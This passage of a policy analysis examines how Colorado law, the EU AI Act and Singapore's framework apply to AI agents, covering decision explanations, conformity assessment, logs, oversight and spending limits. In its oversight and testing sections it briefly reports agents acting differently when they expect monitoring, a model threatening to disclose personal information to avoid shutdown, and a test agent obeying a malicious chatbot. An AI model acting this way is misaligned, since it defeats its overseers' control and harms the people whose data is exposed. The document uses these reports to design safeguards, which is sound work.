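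The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would make the explanations more specific. A company could not just cite its internal policies. A company that relied on an inference or a score would have to disclose it and identify the personal data behind it. The draft would also require a firm that builds another company's model into its product to obtain the available documentation and pass it on to customers.

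That would only partly help with the divided supply chain described earlier. A developer must provide documentation only if it marketed, configured or licensed its technology for such decisions, so an employer that uses a general-purpose agent to screen applicants may receive none. The employer must still explain a rejection, but it has to include details such as the version number only if the developer has provided them.

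Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general takes action. It doesn't get this time if the attorney general does not consider a correction possible, or if it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. New York City's experience suggests that such a small team will depend on complaints.

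The new law still allows lawsuits under existing discrimination law. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share, and the two generally cannot use a contract to shift liability for their own discriminatory conduct. Using automated technology is not a defence. But a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. This test is hard to apply if an agent with a broad goal starts ranking tenants though neither company told it to.

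### When a step "materially influences" a decision

All these duties depend on whether a system "materially influences" a decision. Under the statute, the system's output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the options. This is a lower threshold than New York City's. New York City doesn't require an audit for a hiring score that counts equally with interviewers' scores, but Colorado's draft rules use such a score as an example of what a company must disclose.

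CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, considers the threshold too low. It prefers California's rules, which apply only if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offers two possible tests. Both presume material influence if three things are true:

- The output concerns the person and narrows the options, sets a threshold or contains an inference such as a score or recommendation.
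- The decision-maker reviewed it, or the company used it to screen the information that the decision-maker saw.
- The outcome is consistent with it.

Under the stricter test, a factor is de minimis only if its effect is trifling. A company could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output. Under the looser test, any factor that is not "substantial" is de minimis. The company could then rebut the presumption by showing that a knowledgeable employee with authority to decide had independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome. The department took comments until 26 October 2026 and must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027.

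Both tests suit a ranked list of applicants. To see how they would work for an agent, imagine one that prepares rental applications for a property company. It searches public records, finds an unpaid debt under an applicant's name and concludes that the applicant owes it. It leaves out a reference that arrived late, then writes a one-page summary. An employee reads the summary and rejects the application.

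The conclusion about the debt is an inference about the applicant, so the presumption applies. The missing reference is harder to classify because the agent produced no score or recommendation, yet the omission may have mattered more. Colorado excludes tools that people use "solely" to summarise, organise or route information for human review, whereas Canada includes summaries. This agent does more than summarise, so the exclusion should not apply. But the company could divide the work among several agents and claim the exclusion for the one that writes the summaries.

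If the employee also looked at the applicant's payslips and bank statements, the company could argue under the looser test that this was an independent review of other information. But if the agent decided which documents to put in the file, the employee's review was not really independent. The attorney general could prevent this argument by stating that information selected by an agent does not count as independent of the agent's output. That would bring nearly every decision prepared by an agent under the law, which the industry wants to avoid.

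Splitting the process into steps creates another loophole because the definition refers to "an" output, so a company could argue that each step's output was trivial. It would be better to treat everything the agent did on one application as a single output and ask whether that output affected the result.

The presumption also fits poorly when an agent makes the decision alone, because it was written for a decision-maker who reviews an output or receives screened information. The statute should still apply, since its definition of a consequential decision includes an "action", and an output that is itself the decision clearly affects the outcome. Adding a sentence to the rules could remove the doubt.

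### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered a similar question about credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A woman was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

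EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that calculating the score was itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained it because it generally did not have the information.

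The same gap can arise with an agent. The property company's employee made the final decision but may not know why the reference was missing. The agent's supplier may have the technical information but no duty to the applicant. Under the court's reasoning, an early step can count as a decision even if someone else takes the final step.

The ruling sets a higher threshold than Colorado's law and has more serious consequences. It depends on a factual finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. Once a score qualifies, EU law prohibits the processing unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, with safeguards. Colorado requires only notice, explanation and the rights that follow a refusal.

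This evidence is harder to obtain for an agent. A bank handles thousands of applications with the same type of score, so a court can ask how often the bank follows it. An agent may leave out a late reference in only a few files. A company could instead measure how often employees follow the agent's overall recommendation, but they might agree with it because it is usually right. A better test would be to place known errors in some files and count how many the employees catch before any applicant is affected. If they miss most of them, the agent is in effect making the decision.

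### Assessing what the agent may do

Canada's questionnaire and the EU AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment both start from a system's intended use. An assessment of an agent should start from its permissions, because an organisation can list what it allows the agent to do but not every step the agent will take. The list should cover which records the agent can read, whom it can contact, what it can change, how much it can spend and which of its actions are irreversible. The disability-benefit agent might have permission to read files, request documents and close cases, but not to refuse a claim. The assessor would then score the most harmful action the agent is permitted to take, rather than the action it is expected to take.

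Actions that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. An agent that can read medical records and send emails can disclose them. Twelve permitted actions form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, too many for an assessor to examine one by one. The assessor could instead look for a few dangerous types of combination, such as access to private data together with a way to send it out.

Canada should also reverse its rule on unknown answers, so that an assessor who does not know an answer selects the highest score. Many agents would then start at Level III or IV, which could be excessive for routine work. But a department could lower the score by testing the agent or removing a permission, and either step would reduce the risk or the uncertainty about it. The assessment's reliability depends on the controls that enforce limits on tools and permissions. Singapore's framework for AI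 agents covers these controls in more detail.

The other change is to specify which events require a new assessment. The table compares the existing rules with a possible rule for agents.

| Event | Canada | Colorado from 2027 | Possible rule for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool or wider permission | New assessment if functionality or scope changes; the guide on agents names tools and permissions | No assessment | Reassess before the agent can use it |
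| New or retrained model | New assessment only if it significantly affects how the system works | Developer notifies deployer of a material update | Repeat the tests, and reassess if results change |
| New group of people affected | New assessment | No assessment | Reassess before use |
| Drift without a recorded change | Scheduled monitoring and review | No assessment | Reassess when a measured result passes a set limit |

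For the last event, the department would have to choose its measures in advance. For the benefit agent, these could be the share of files closed without a reply, the share of its actions that staff reverse and the number of forbidden actions it attempts. A serious incident should also trigger a reassessment. To keep costs down, the department could repeat only the parts of the assessment that the event affects, although a series of small updates could hide a gradual expansion of the agent's powers. A full reassessment at fixed intervals would guard against that.

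Canada could make these changes by amending its Directive and questionnaire. Colorado would probably need another statute, because its legislature has just removed the duty to assess.

### What rights after a decision can and cannot replace

A reasonable argument for Colorado's approach is that, if nobody can forecast an agent's steps well, a good explanation of what happened may be worth more than a long forecast. The rejected tenant could learn about the debt, show that it belongs to someone else and ask for a new decision. Such complaints can reveal faults that no assessor anticipated, and a company could use them to update its assessment.

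However, the explanation requires a record of the agent's steps. Colorado's statute gives version identifiers and lists of changes as examples of the records a company may keep, but it does not mention an action log. Without a log, the property company might be unable to find out that the agent had left out a reference. The right to correction also excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so the tenant could correct the debt but not the agent's opinion that the tenant is unreliable.

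These rights also come late. An agent that handles 200 applications a day can make 6,000 decisions before the first explanation is due. A human reviewer may then agree that the agent wrongly rejected the tenant, but by then the company may have let the flat to someone else. An explanation given to one person also cannot show that an agent rejects one group more often than another, because that requires data on many applicants.

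Some people never receive these rights. Colorado excludes "search" from its definition of a consequential decision, so an employer could argue that it owes nothing to the people its recruiting agent passes over in a database. The law also protects only the person the decision is about. If the rental agent emails the applicant's former partner and reveals a confidential address, the partner gets no notice or review, because the company made no decision about them. An assessment of the agent's permissions could identify that risk in advance.

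## The EU AI Act applied to AI agents

The EU AI Act regulates AI much as older laws regulate lifts and toys. A company must check certain systems against a list of requirements before selling them, monitor them in use and report serious incidents. The Act calls the developer the "provider", but a company can also become a provider without building the system. Compensation for harm falls mostly under national law and the EU's Product Liability Directive.

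### Sorting systems by intended purpose

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an independent safety check, such as a lift, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that a provider may exempt a listed system if it judges the risk insignificant, for instance because the system only does preparatory work. The authorities can overrule that judgement.

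Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, according to its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under this definition, an agent's technical design has almost no effect on which rules apply to it. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that screens CVs must meet all the high-risk requirements, while one built in the same way to summarise meeting notes has to meet only transparency rules.

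The Act does not define AI agents. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents need no separate category because the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them. An AI system under the Act may have "varying levels of autonomy" and may influence "physical or virtual environments", which fits software that sends emails and changes files. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

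The Act applies to agents, but a general-purpose agent has no single purpose by which to classify it. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) would classify a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote such uses.

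According to the law firm Arthur Cox, linked systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, count as one system under the Act if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A company therefore could not avoid the Act by dividing work among several agents, though it might avoid Colorado's law that way. Arthur Cox also reports that human involvement does not change the classification, whereas in New York City an employer can avoid an audit by giving a recruiter's view as much weight as the system's output.

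According to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, the draft was open for consultation until 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have started.

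| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including for agents that interact with people; enforcement powers of the Commission and national authorities |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

According to the draft guidelines, the Act covers high-risk systems that predate a cut-off, originally 2 August 2026, only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private company's older agent that changes through memory and use, but is not redesigned, could therefore remain exempt indefinitely.

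### A manager asks an office agent to shortlist applicants

Suppose an accounting firm buys an office agent that can read email, edit documents and manage calendars. A manager tells it to shortlist applicants for a vacancy. The agent reads 200 CVs, ranks the applicants, invites ten to an interview and sends rejections to the rest. This is a high-risk use. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Act Update* that under the draft guidelines even scoring CVs for a human recruiter is high-risk.

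If the supplier advertised the agent for any office task and did not consistently exclude recruitment, the draft guidelines would make the agent high-risk under Article 6(2) and Annex III from the day it went on sale. The supplier is the provider, and the accounting firm is only a deployer.

If the supplier clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, the agent was not high-risk when the firm bought it. In that case, the firm becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c), which covers anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A one-sentence instruction from a manager could therefore give an accounting firm a provider's duties for software it cannot inspect.

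The Digital Omnibus was meant to make this easier. *Article 25*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, now requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, a list of known limitations and failures, and access for testing, but not if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier that excludes recruitment carefully enough to stay out of the high-risk category has probably met that condition too. If so, the accounting firm would become the provider, but the supplier would not have to help it under this rule. Article 25(4) also requires a high-risk provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and assistance, but a supplier that has ruled out the use has little reason to sign.

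The accounting firm might reply that it never modified the agent's purpose. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) clear when a company builds a recruiting tool on top of a general system, but less clear when staff use a general assistant to summarise or compare CVs and then rank the applicants themselves. A low threshold for what counts as modifying the purpose would turn many ordinary employers into providers, which Schnurr thinks would conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

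The manager might also say only "deal with the vacancy", and the agent might then decide to rank the applicants. Article 25(1)(c) fits this case poorly because, as Schnurr puts it, the purpose emerges from the agent's behaviour "rather than from a deliberate deployment choice". A regulator could answer that giving an agent a broad instruction and access to a recruitment mailbox is such a choice. That answer is weaker if the agent came across the CVs in the manager's own inbox.

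Nannini and colleagues advise suppliers of general-purpose agents either to exclude high-risk uses by both technical means and contract, or to design for the strictest category they can foresee. A supplier could, for example, make its agent refuse to rank job applicants. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could count an exclusion as "clearly specified" only if the supplier has built such a block. The block would sometimes fail, but it would protect applicants better than a contract clause that the manager using the agent has never read.

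### Conformity assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security. For recruitment and most other Annex III uses, *Article 43* requires the provider to do this assessment internally, with no outside body involved, so the accounting firm would assess its own compliance.

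The procedure works best for a finished product with a measurable standard of success. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object in *Regulating AI Agents* that many of an agent's tasks have no single correct answer to measure accuracy against. For example, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance may have to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities.

An agent's performance also depends on where it works. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Today's models are more capable, but the comparison is still useful because the system was the same in both offices. A provider that had tested it only at Anthropic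 would have been misled.

Even a realistic test can miss how an agent behaves in use. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they don't. Testing therefore has to continue after deployment, when an agent has less reason to treat a task as a test.

### Substantial modification and planned changes

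A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. A deployer who makes such a change becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b). Schnurr notes that, under general EU product guidance, the new assessment need not repeat tests of anything the change did not affect.

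Changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording could include an agent that remembers recruiters' feedback, even if its underlying model stays the same.

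These rules suit changes that someone makes on a known date or can predict, but an agent's behaviour may drift as its memory fills. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, the Act in effect bans such agents from high-risk uses until providers can trace the drift.

A provider could prepare for drift by limiting its effects, without predicting how the agent will change. The documentation for the shortlisting agent might allow it to learn from recruiters' feedback as long as it screens the same 500 test applications every week. If more than ten decisions differed from the original results, or any group's impact ratio fell below 0.8, the provider would stop the learning and reassess the agent. These figures are illustrative, and an agent could still drift in ways the test set does not detect.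 But a documented limit gives an authority something to check, unlike a statement that the agent "adapts to its users".

Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one costs more at the start but leaves room for later changes, such as a new version of the underlying model. Schnurr suggests that the Commission make the boundary more predictable by publishing examples of changes that do and do not count, as EU guidance on software in medical devices already does. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on the subject, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

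An agent may also change its own set-up, for instance by bringing in another AI system to help. Article 25 transfers responsibility to whoever makes a substantial modification, but here no company made the change. The original provider presumably remains responsible, although the text does not specify this.

### Logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. This is a considerable advantage over Colorado's statute, which does not mention action logs.

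The duty is easiest to meet when everything important happens inside one system, but the shortlisting agent works through an email server, a calendar and perhaps other agents, each with separate records. Its log might show that it opened only 160 of the 200 CVs, but not why it skipped the other 40.

Reed and colleagues warn that a language model asked to explain its reasoning will produce a plausible answer that is not necessarily true. The log should therefore record what the agent read, its instructions and the permissions it used. An investigator could then test an explanation by rerunning the task with one detail changed.

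### Human oversight

*Article 14* requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and halt it "in a safe state". These oversight measures must match the system's risks and level of autonomy. *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Overriding an output prevents harm only if the output has not yet taken effect. If the manager stops the shortlisting agent after it has rejected 90 people, they will already have received their rejection emails. A safe design would hold the rejections until someone released them, though the manager might release them without checking them.

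Nannini and colleagues suggest setting oversight separately for each action. Each action would inherit a risk rating from the type of decision and the business process it belongs to. Software would combine this rating with current information, such as the model's confidence and who would be affected, to decide whether a person must approve the action. The shortlisting agent might book a meeting room by itself but need approval to reject an applicant.

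A stop button also has to work when the agent's goal gives it a reason to keep running. Gardhouse and colleagues describe another of Anthropic's experiments, in which Claude learned from emails in a simulated company that managers planned to shut it down. Claude threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, may teach agents to evade oversight. They want software outside the model to enforce its permissions. An agent that only needs to read email, for instance, should be unable to send or delete it.

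### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The duty applies to public bodies (such as a city council), private companies that provide public services, and certain deployers in banking and insurance. An ordinary private employer such as the accounting firm is exempt.

The assessment starts with a description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system. Suppose the council bought the office agent to handle correspondence, and the supplier had excluded recruitment. The council did not need an assessment then, because the agent was not high-risk. It becomes high-risk when a manager asks it to shortlist job applicants, and it may finish within minutes, which leaves the council no realistic opportunity to carry out an assessment.

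For this reason, the council would need to assess the agent's permissions, as proposed above for Canada, before anyone thought of a high-risk use. The council would then notice that the agent could open the recruitment mailbox, and it could block or assess that access. Nannini and colleagues likewise consider the provider's most basic task to be listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The Commission plans a template for Article 27 assessments, which could include such a list.

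### Monitoring after sale

Providers must collect and review experience from the use of their systems, so that they can correct faults. This post-deployment monitoring is the part of the Act most likely to detect drift. However, deployers hold most of the evidence in their records, and their results may be hard to compare with one another, as with the pooled hiring data in New York City.

Faults can also arise from the way products interact. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first provider updates its system to make it more accurate for elderly patients, as planned in its conformity assessment. The estimates now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may become less reliable even though it hasn't changed. Each provider could monitor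 its own product properly and still miss the cause. The same could happen more often to an agent that relies on other companies' agents, because it may choose different ones for each task.

### Serious-incident reports

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than a deadline that runs from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.

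| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

If a deployer cannot reach the provider within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties, as Freshfields explains.

The reporting deadlines work well for sudden failures that people notice. Unlawful discrimination by the shortlisting agent could also be a serious incident, but it might show up only in statistics on hundreds of applications. Since the deadline depends on when the company becomes aware of the incident, a company that monitors its agent poorly may never have to report.

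Article 73 also forbids the provider from altering the system during an investigation in ways that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it first informs the authorities. An agent with a memory changes as it works, so the provider would have to pause it, or at least immediately save a copy of its memory, instructions and model version. Otherwise investigators might examine an agent that no longer behaves as it did at the time of the incident.

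Article 73 requires reports only for high-risk systems. If the office agent deleted a client's accounts while tidying files, its provider would not have to report the deletion unless the agent was high-risk for another reason.

### Duties on the underlying model

Most agents run on a general-purpose model, which the Act regulates separately. Every provider of such a model must supply technical documentation to companies that build on it. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could cause significant harm across the EU. According to Nannini and colleagues, a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that designation.

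Providers of these models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, secure them and manage the risks. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities under a separate provision, Article 55, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model rarely takes on these duties, because under Commission guidelines it would have to modify the model using more than a third of its original training compute.

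The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, companies that follow it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. The Code lists learning by AI systems after release and collusion between them as possible sources of risk.

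The tests must show what the model can do as part of a larger system, so a company has to give the model tools and supporting software rather than just ask it isolated questions. If the company finds an unacceptable risk, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The Code suits agents better than the high-risk rules do, because its tests depend on what a model can do rather than what its provider says it is for. But the Code targets systemic risks, and an office agent that rejects older applicants at one accounting firm does not create one. Gardhouse and colleagues still think some safeguards belong at the model level. For example, preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable than expecting every agent builder to filter it out.

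### Whether the Act can be made to work

Gardhouse and colleagues believe that the Act's structure is wrong for agents. They say it centres on artefacts, meaning individual models and systems with clear boundaries, although many risks arise only when an agent is working in a particular setting. They also describe a "many hands" problem, in which several companies contribute to an agent and disclosure between them does not enable any one of them to manage the whole. They further object that authorities monitor only intermittently, while agents act continuously. They conclude that policymakers need to change course soon.

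Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that legislators deliberately defined AI systems by what they do, so that the law would not need amending for each new design. They set out twelve steps by which an agent's provider could comply, though they accept that agents whose behaviour changes in ways that cannot be traced would not comply. Schnurr is also optimistic, and expects clearer guidance to resolve much of the uncertainty. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a flexible reading of the Act.

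The criticism about artefacts can be partly answered. The draft guidelines would treat linked agents as one system, and a planned-change limit can govern an agent's behaviour without freezing its software. Much depends on the technical standards that will turn the Act's general requirements into tests. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues wrote that the European standards bodies aimed to finish these standards by the end of the year, but that the risk management standard alone had received more than 400 requests for reconsideration.

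The "many hands" criticism is harder to answer. The amended Article 25 would give a new provider the information it needs, but the supplier can opt out in advance. Guidelines could narrow the opt-out, but only an amendment could remove it.

Intermittent monitoring is the most serious of the three problems, because better definitions would not let an authority see what an agent does between reports. Gardhouse and colleagues add that enforcement is divided between national authorities and the AI Office, and that governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise. Reed and colleagues also want regulation, which is now reactive, to become active.

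Giving authorities full live access to agents would expose a lot of personal data, and few authorities could staff the monitoring. A cheaper option would be for providers of high-risk agents to automatically send a few figures each week, such as how many actions the controls blocked and how many decisions staff reversed. An authority could ask for the logs when a figure changed sharply. The authority would have to specify which figures to send, because providers could otherwise choose flattering ones. It would also need people who know how to test agents. The Commission has begun to look for them by including the evaluation of agents' safety and security in a recent call for tenders.

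## Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's guidance for AI agents gives more weight to what an agent is able to do than does the EU AI Act, which classifies a system by its intended purpose. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the guidance on 22 January 2026. A press release from the digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Version 1.5, the current text of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and draws on comments from more than 60 companies.

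The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. An auditor could use the framework as a list of criteria, and a court might treat it as evidence of what reasonable care involves. It is a loose standard for either purpose because IMDA phrases much of it as things to "consider".

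### What IMDA asks organisations to do

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (its freedom to decide how to reach a goal). An organisation can reduce risk by restricting either. An agent that plans its own work but can only read files may be safer than one that follows a fixed procedure but can delete them.

The framework has four parts. In the first, IMDA asks organisations to limit the risk before they deploy an agent. They should give it only the tools and data it needs, and nobody should be able to give an agent wider permissions than their own. Like Nannini and colleagues, IMDA prefers technical blocks to written prompts, which an agent may ignore or misread.

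The second part of the framework covers human responsibility. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and monitor them, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report faults. PwC Singapore, for example, gives each agent application an owner who remains accountable for its use. If an outside supplier provides the agent, IMDA advises the organisation to ask for logs and for narrowly scoped access credentials. If the supplier refuses, the organisation should restrict the agent's access to sensitive data or find another product. This partly addresses the divided supply chain, since the organisation can cut an agent's access without the supplier's cooperation.

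The third part covers technical controls and testing. IMDA wants organisations to test the whole sequence of steps an agent takes, repeatedly and in realistic conditions. Google and three Singapore agencies did this with agents that operate a web browser as a person would. In one task, an agent helped citizens apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application did not need. Its reasoning log showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had been given. In another task, the agent visited arbitrary web addresses in some runs when a malicious chatbot told it to.

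After testing, organisations should release an agent gradually and review it again when its model, tools or surroundings change. GovTech, the government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools.

The last part concerns end users. People should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and which human to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training, including enough practice to do the job themselves if the agent fails. These duties do little for third parties who are not users of the agent, such as a supplier that receives a mistaken order from it.

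### A purchasing agent with a spending cap

Dayos, a business software company, shows how IMDA's advice can work in practice. It scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a human could realistically review it. Its agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate.

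A company could use the same method to govern an agent that buys office supplies. It might let the agent spend up to S$500 per order and S$5,000 per month.

| Runs freely | Needs a person's approval | Barred |
|---|---|---|
| Searching catalogues and comparing prices | Any order above S$500 | Raising its own spending cap |
| Asking approved suppliers for quotes | A first order from a new supplier | Changing a supplier's bank details |
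| Ordering returnable items from approved suppliers, within both limits | A price or quantity far above the usual level | Signing a lease or taking out a loan |
| Tracking deliveries | Anything non-refundable, or a subscription that renews itself | Editing its log or lending its credentials to another agent |

IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but lets users set an amount below which payments don't need it. The first column relies on that option and on the company's ability to return the goods.

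An agent can easily get around the limit per order without intending to. If it needs ten chairs at S$490 each, it might place ten orders, spend S$4,900 and never trigger an approval. The monthly limit caps the damage, but the software should also add together similar orders placed within a few days. If several agents share the budget and S$200 remains, two that check the balance at the same moment can each spend S$200. The payment system therefore has to reserve the money before it places an order.

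According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), common authorisation standards can record who delegated a task to whom, but they do not automatically narrow the authority at each handover or account for what the agent has already done. Five helper agents that each inherit a S$5,000 limit could together spend S$25,000 unless their spending counts towards a single shared limit.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, enforces a ceiling of this kind on its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which records the agent may use and the most it may pay out. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. Trading firms put comparable limits on automatic trading. A ceiling limits how much a mistake can cost, but an agent can still make mistakes below it, such as buying the wrong chairs for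 less than S$500.

### Legal acts that no agent may perform

IMDA's limits apply inside the company, and a seller may know nothing about them. If a fault lets the purchasing agent order S$40,000 of laptops, the company and the seller will disagree about whether the order is binding. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) addresses this question for EU contract law.

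They would make an agent's contracts valid even if no human reviewed them, and would normally attribute those contracts to whoever deployed the agent. Internal limits on the agent would not bind the other party unless that party knew or should have known that the agent was exceeding its authority. The company would therefore have to pay for the laptops if the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

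To protect itself, the company could publish the limits of the agent's authority through what Hacker and Holweg call a traffic light. It would choose a standard grade of authority in advance, shown to people as a colour and to other software as a certificate. For the purchasing agent, green might cover supplies up to S$500, amber might mean that a named person must confirm the order, and red might cover leases and loans. A seller that accepted a red order could not enforce it. The certificate matters because someone can manipulate an agent into claiming, in ordinary text, authority it does not have.

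This would be a sensible way to assign the loss, because the company can easily set and publish the cap, while a seller has no way to discover a private instruction. Small sellers without software to read the certificates would still be at risk, since a court might decide that they should have known about the cap.

Hacker and Holweg also want a statutory list of transactions that no AI agent may conclude, or that need stronger safeguards. The list could include selling a company's core assets, changing its corporate structure and making commitments above a standard value, which they suggest setting at €1 million, depending on the sector. German law already places similar limits on human agents, and even a general commercial representative has no authority to sell the whole business.

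Everyone would know the limits on such a list without checking a certificate, so the list suits rare and catastrophic acts. It would not protect a small company from a €200,000 order that could bankrupt it, and an agent could split a large commitment into smaller ones, as with the chairs. Extending the list could also block routine uses of agents. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of conference slides on the law of delegation, asks whether a human should always be required for contract formation, waivers of legal rights, consent to the processing of sensitive data and several other acts. Waiving rights is a reasonable candidate, because people seldom do it and may not be able to reverse it. But if every contract required a human, a purchasing agent could not buy even basic office supplies on its own.

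### Identifying the agent and recording its actions

All these rules require a way to tell which agent acted and who is responsible for it. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. It also recommends that organisations keep a central register of these identities and record whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not work well when one agent serves several people with different permissions or creates further agents.

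*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a verifiable chain of authority, so that a seller could check who authorised an agent and on what conditions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would extend the chain to helper agents. Each helper would receive a credential derived from the credential of the agent that created it, and its permissions could not exceed a set ceiling. The accountable person could see a record of the helper's acts.

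Some of the technology is already in use. Staufer and colleagues found that, of the 30 agents in their index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests, which lets a website confirm where they come from. The signature identifies the product but not the customer using it, and a seller with an unpaid invoice needs to know who the customer is.

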